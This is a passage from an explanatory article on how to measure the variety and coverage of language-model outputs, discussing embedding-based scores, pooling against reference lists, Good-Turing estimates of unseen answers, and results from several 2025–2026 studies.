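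In a further test, they pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt, picked the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own style of answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight lies between the two, but we cannot tell whether it is high without knowing what 25 independent writers would score.

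Jiang and colleagues' measure of variety does not include quality, but they also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and language-model judges agreed less well with people's ratings when people considered the answers about equally good. A judge may therefore favour one of several equally good answers, and training on its scores could teach a model to stop producing the others. The utility score in *NoveltyBench* also depends on a reward model, so it may undervalue some good alternatives.

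The 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also had an average within-model similarity of about 0.8. When the researchers counted the models' metaphors for time directly, rivers dominated, but the effective number of metaphors, computed like the Vendi score from the share of each, was 6.23. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86. Most of the difference came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors to choose from. A list gives the reader more choice, but counting every item on it can make a model look varied even if it gives every user the same list.

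The choice of measure also helps explain why studies disagree about whether prompts can increase variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of each model's answers spread over 66% more effective dimensions. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea about doubled. The instruction changed the wording, but there is little evidence that it gave the models more ideas.

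### Narrow answers to factual questions

An evaluator can compare variety with coverage when someone has published a list of valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to write about a well-known member of some profession, such as a chemist, and compared the names they chose with Wikipedia's lists. In ten attempts, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Models kept giving Euclid's proof when asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although mathematicians know about 200 other proofs.

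A model that gives everyone similar answers can be correct every time, so a test of accuracy would not detect the lack of variety. Tests of originality can miss it too. *AlienBench* (2026) had ten models describe alien creatures, and three model judges scored how far each description departed from life on Earth. The models' averages ranged from 3.28 to 6.55, while the average for a sample of people was 1.93. These scores measure the novelty of each description separately, so a model that described the same bizarre creature to everyone could still rank first.

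More capable models do not reliably give more varied answers. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.32 between variety on *NoveltyBench* and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation is weak, but because it is negative, it gives no reason to expect that variety will increase as models become more capable.

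### How much variety a prompt calls for

A request for the fastest land animal has only one right answer, so variety in the replies would mean that some are wrong, while a request for any land animal has thousands. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, treat dull repetition and invented facts as two forms of the same error. The model's range of answers is narrower than the prompt allows when it repeats itself, and wider when it invents facts.

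Nobody can count the acceptable poems about the moon, but one can often tell which of two prompts allows more. Yu and colleagues built 9,300 pairs of prompts on this principle:

| Smaller range | Larger range |
|---|---|
| Write a poem about the moon | Write anything except a poem about the moon |
| Choose cyan or pink | Choose one of six colours |
| Write a program that converts one file format to another | Write any program |
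| Suggest an idea for a song | Suggest an idea for a song, poem, film or book |

A measure of variety passes if it gives a higher value to a model's answers to the second prompt. The most successful measures were versions of EigenScore. One version embeds ten answers and takes the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, which grows as the answers spread out in more directions. On answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it ordered 72% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% for a measure of shared wording and 60% for perplexity, which reflects how low a probability the model assigns to its own words.

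When a pair fails, either the measure or the model may be at fault. Suppose a model always says "cheetah" when asked for the fastest land animal and always says "dog" when asked for any land animal. Even a perfect measure would fail this pair, because the model's answers don't vary for either prompt. Yu and colleagues assume that the models' ranges are roughly right when comparing measures, and that the measures are roughly right when comparing models. Under the second assumption, larger models were no better at matching their range to the prompt. With the same version of EigenScore, the smallest of three Qwen models got 75% of the pairs right and the largest got 59%.

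By this measure, all five models also gave more varied answers when a prompt was so vague that a helpful assistant should have asked what the user meant. The right response to such a prompt may be a single question, in which case a high variety score would again be a bad sign.

### Pooling the answers of many systems

Measuring recall requires an estimate of the good outputs a model could have produced but did not. Evaluators of search engines face the same difficulty, because nobody can read every document on the web to find the relevant ones. They usually use pooling, in which they collect the top results from many systems, have people judge them, and treat the relevant ones as the complete set of relevant documents. Evaluators of language models can likewise pool the good answers from many models.

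If all the good answers count equally, the result is related to true recall by

$$\text{recall} = \text{pooled recall} \times \text{share of all good answers that are in the pool}$$

Pooled recall therefore overstates true recall whenever the whole group misses something. When naming famous people, for example, the ten models tested by Kirsten and colleagues together covered only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. A model that named half of the pool would have a pooled recall of 0.5, but a recall of 0.12 against the best-covered list and 0.01 against the worst-covered. The lists include many obscure people whom a user might not miss, but they are also incomplete, so the true shortfall could be smaller or larger.

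Pooling can also penalise a model whose outputs were not in the pool, because a good answer that the pooled models all missed counts as an error until somebody judges it and adds it.

The pool can be widened by adding answers from people or by prompting the models for more. Kirsten and colleagues asked for one new answer at a time, listing those the model had already given. In the most extreme case, ordinary prompting produced only about 1% as much variety as this method. With ten answers per method, asking for alternatives in a normal conversation worked about as well, and asking for several names at once helped less. Every entry in a pool built this way needs checking, because 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated one it had been told to avoid, and 71% of Qwen 2.5's names were invalid.

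### Estimating what a model has yet to show

A second method uses only the system's own outputs. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 outputs, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 120 are the only ones of their kind. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next output has about a 12% chance of being a kind that has not appeared yet.

To see why, imagine removing each of the 1,000 outputs in turn and asking whether the other 999 contain its kind. The answer is no for exactly the 120 that appeared once. So 12% of the time, an output was new relative to the rest of the sample. In symbols, a kind with probability p is still missing after N draws with probability (1 − p)^N. The unseen probability and the share of kinds that appear once therefore have nearly the same expected value:

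$$\mathbb{E}[\text{unseen}] = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^N, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{f_1}{N}\Big] = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^{N-1}$$

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, and the sums run over all kinds. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the same count to the facts in the training data in its theorem about unavoidable false outputs.

The estimate works for any distribution, but its guaranteed accuracy is modest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that puts the error, with 95% confidence, below 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and below 1.6 points for 100,000. The bound allows for the worst case, and the typical error in an example like the one above would be a point or two.

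Sorting outputs into kinds is a more serious source of error. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, 1,000 essays will all be unique and the method will estimate that 100% remains unseen. If all essays on the same topic count as one kind, the estimate will be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Good-Turing to track how much more further samples from language models would reveal. It treats its curves as upper limits because the method still counts some paraphrases as separate kinds.

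The estimate covers only what the model has yet to produce under the same prompt and settings, so it leaves out anything the model can never produce. After 1,000 answers about the stripped screw, the first chatbot will have given A about 600 times and B and E about 200 times each. No kind of answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is that the chatbot has no new kinds left to give, which is correct. But the chatbot never gives C or D, which make up 30% of people's answers. The estimate misleads in the other direction for the program that strings random words together, where it stays near 100% even though none of the unseen output is worth reading.

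An estimate of a model's variety based on one prompt can miss outputs that the model would produce for another. In the poems collected for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, models that repeated themselves on common forms and topics came close to human variety on some rare or unusual prompts. So a low estimate for "write a poem" does not show that a model can write only a few kinds of poem.

### Good-Turing estimates for language models

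Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a relative of the Good-Turing estimate to predict how many further kinds a model would produce if sampling continued. For a second sample as large as the first, the prediction is roughly

$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots$$

where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice, and so on. If 120 kinds appear once, 40 twice, 20 three times and 10 four times, the next 1,000 outputs should contain about 90 new kinds. For longer predictions, the method smooths these terms, which would otherwise swing wildly.

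Li and colleagues asked each of several models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. Before estimating how many theorems each model knew, they checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases so that invented theorems would not count as knowledge. GPT-3.5 named 868 valid theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But GPT-4o's estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064, because the number of theorems fell more steeply between those it named once and those it named several times.

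They also asked each model for 1,000 descriptions of a dream job. GPT-4o gave 409 kinds, about a quarter of its estimated total of 1,680. DeepSeek-V3 gave only seven kinds, but this was a larger share of its range because its estimated total was ten.

To test the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but they extended at most three times beyond the visible sample, whereas the published totals extend 100 times beyond it. Extrapolating that far makes the estimate very sensitive to rare theorems. With a common setting of the method, each theorem that appears once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, and each that appears twice subtracts about 26. Counting one theorem as two because it appears under two names would raise the estimated total by about 43, and three such mistakes would account for the whole gap between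 GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The totals mainly suggest that much remains unseen.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used a version of the Good-Turing estimate in a safer way that requires no prediction beyond the data. They split 1.7 million responses from 27 models, on 155 topics, into 70 million claims, and computed the effective number of different claims per topic. Comparing samples of equal size would favor repetitive models, because 1,000 claims may cover nearly everything a narrow model would say but only a fraction of what a broad one would. They therefore used the estimate to cut the samples down until each covered the same share of its model's distribution.

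Variety rose over time in every family of models except Qwen. This trend counts against the view that models are steadily becoming more alike. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with at least 3,110 for the top 40 web pages from a Google search. Giving models search results increased their variety. Larger models had less variety than smaller ones, but Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the smaller models' extra variety may come from false claims.

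An evaluator can also apply the estimate to a reference collection. If 45 of 300 human answers to a prompt are the only ones of their kind, about 15% of the answers people would give are of kinds missing from the collection, and recall measured against it doesn't cover them. This works only if people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set of human answers to three prompts, but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of it.
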